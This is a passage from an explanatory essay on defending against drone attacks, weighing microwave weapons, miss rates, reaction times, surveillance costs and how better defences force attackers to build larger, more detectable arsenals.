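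High-powered microwaves are more promising because they disrupt a drone's electronics whether or not the drone relies on a signal. In an American military demonstration, a microwave weapon called Leonidas reportedly stopped all 61 drones, some of them in swarms, according to Norsk luftvern's *Soft Kill* (2026).

A weapon that stopped all 61 drones in a demonstration could still miss others. One that missed nearly 5% of drones would have about a one in 20 chance of stopping 61 in a row. At that miss rate, almost 50 of a thousand drones would get through, and a real attack would be harder to stop than a demonstration. The newer version has a range of about two kilometres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 72 seconds. Somebody has to detect the drone, decide it is a threat and fire within that time.

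### Finding the army or defending the target

Early detection protects every possible target at once, but it requires collecting information about many innocent buyers. Defending a target affects far fewer people, and when the defenders make a mistake, a hobbyist usually loses a drone. However, the attacker chooses where to strike, and no country can put a microwave weapon beside every school, substation and official's home.

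Target defence also reduces privacy. In a Techdirt article, the lawyer Anne Toomey McKenna describes how fear of drones helped to justify much wider surveillance at the World Cup, where the federal government spent more than $1 billion on security. One useful limit in the July rule is that police may not use their counter-drone powers solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, though they can use evidence they come across while protecting people.

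Good defences also make a private army easier to find. If they stop nine drones out of ten, an attacker who needs ten hits has to launch about a hundred instead of ten. He then needs ten times as many explosives, and somewhere to keep them.
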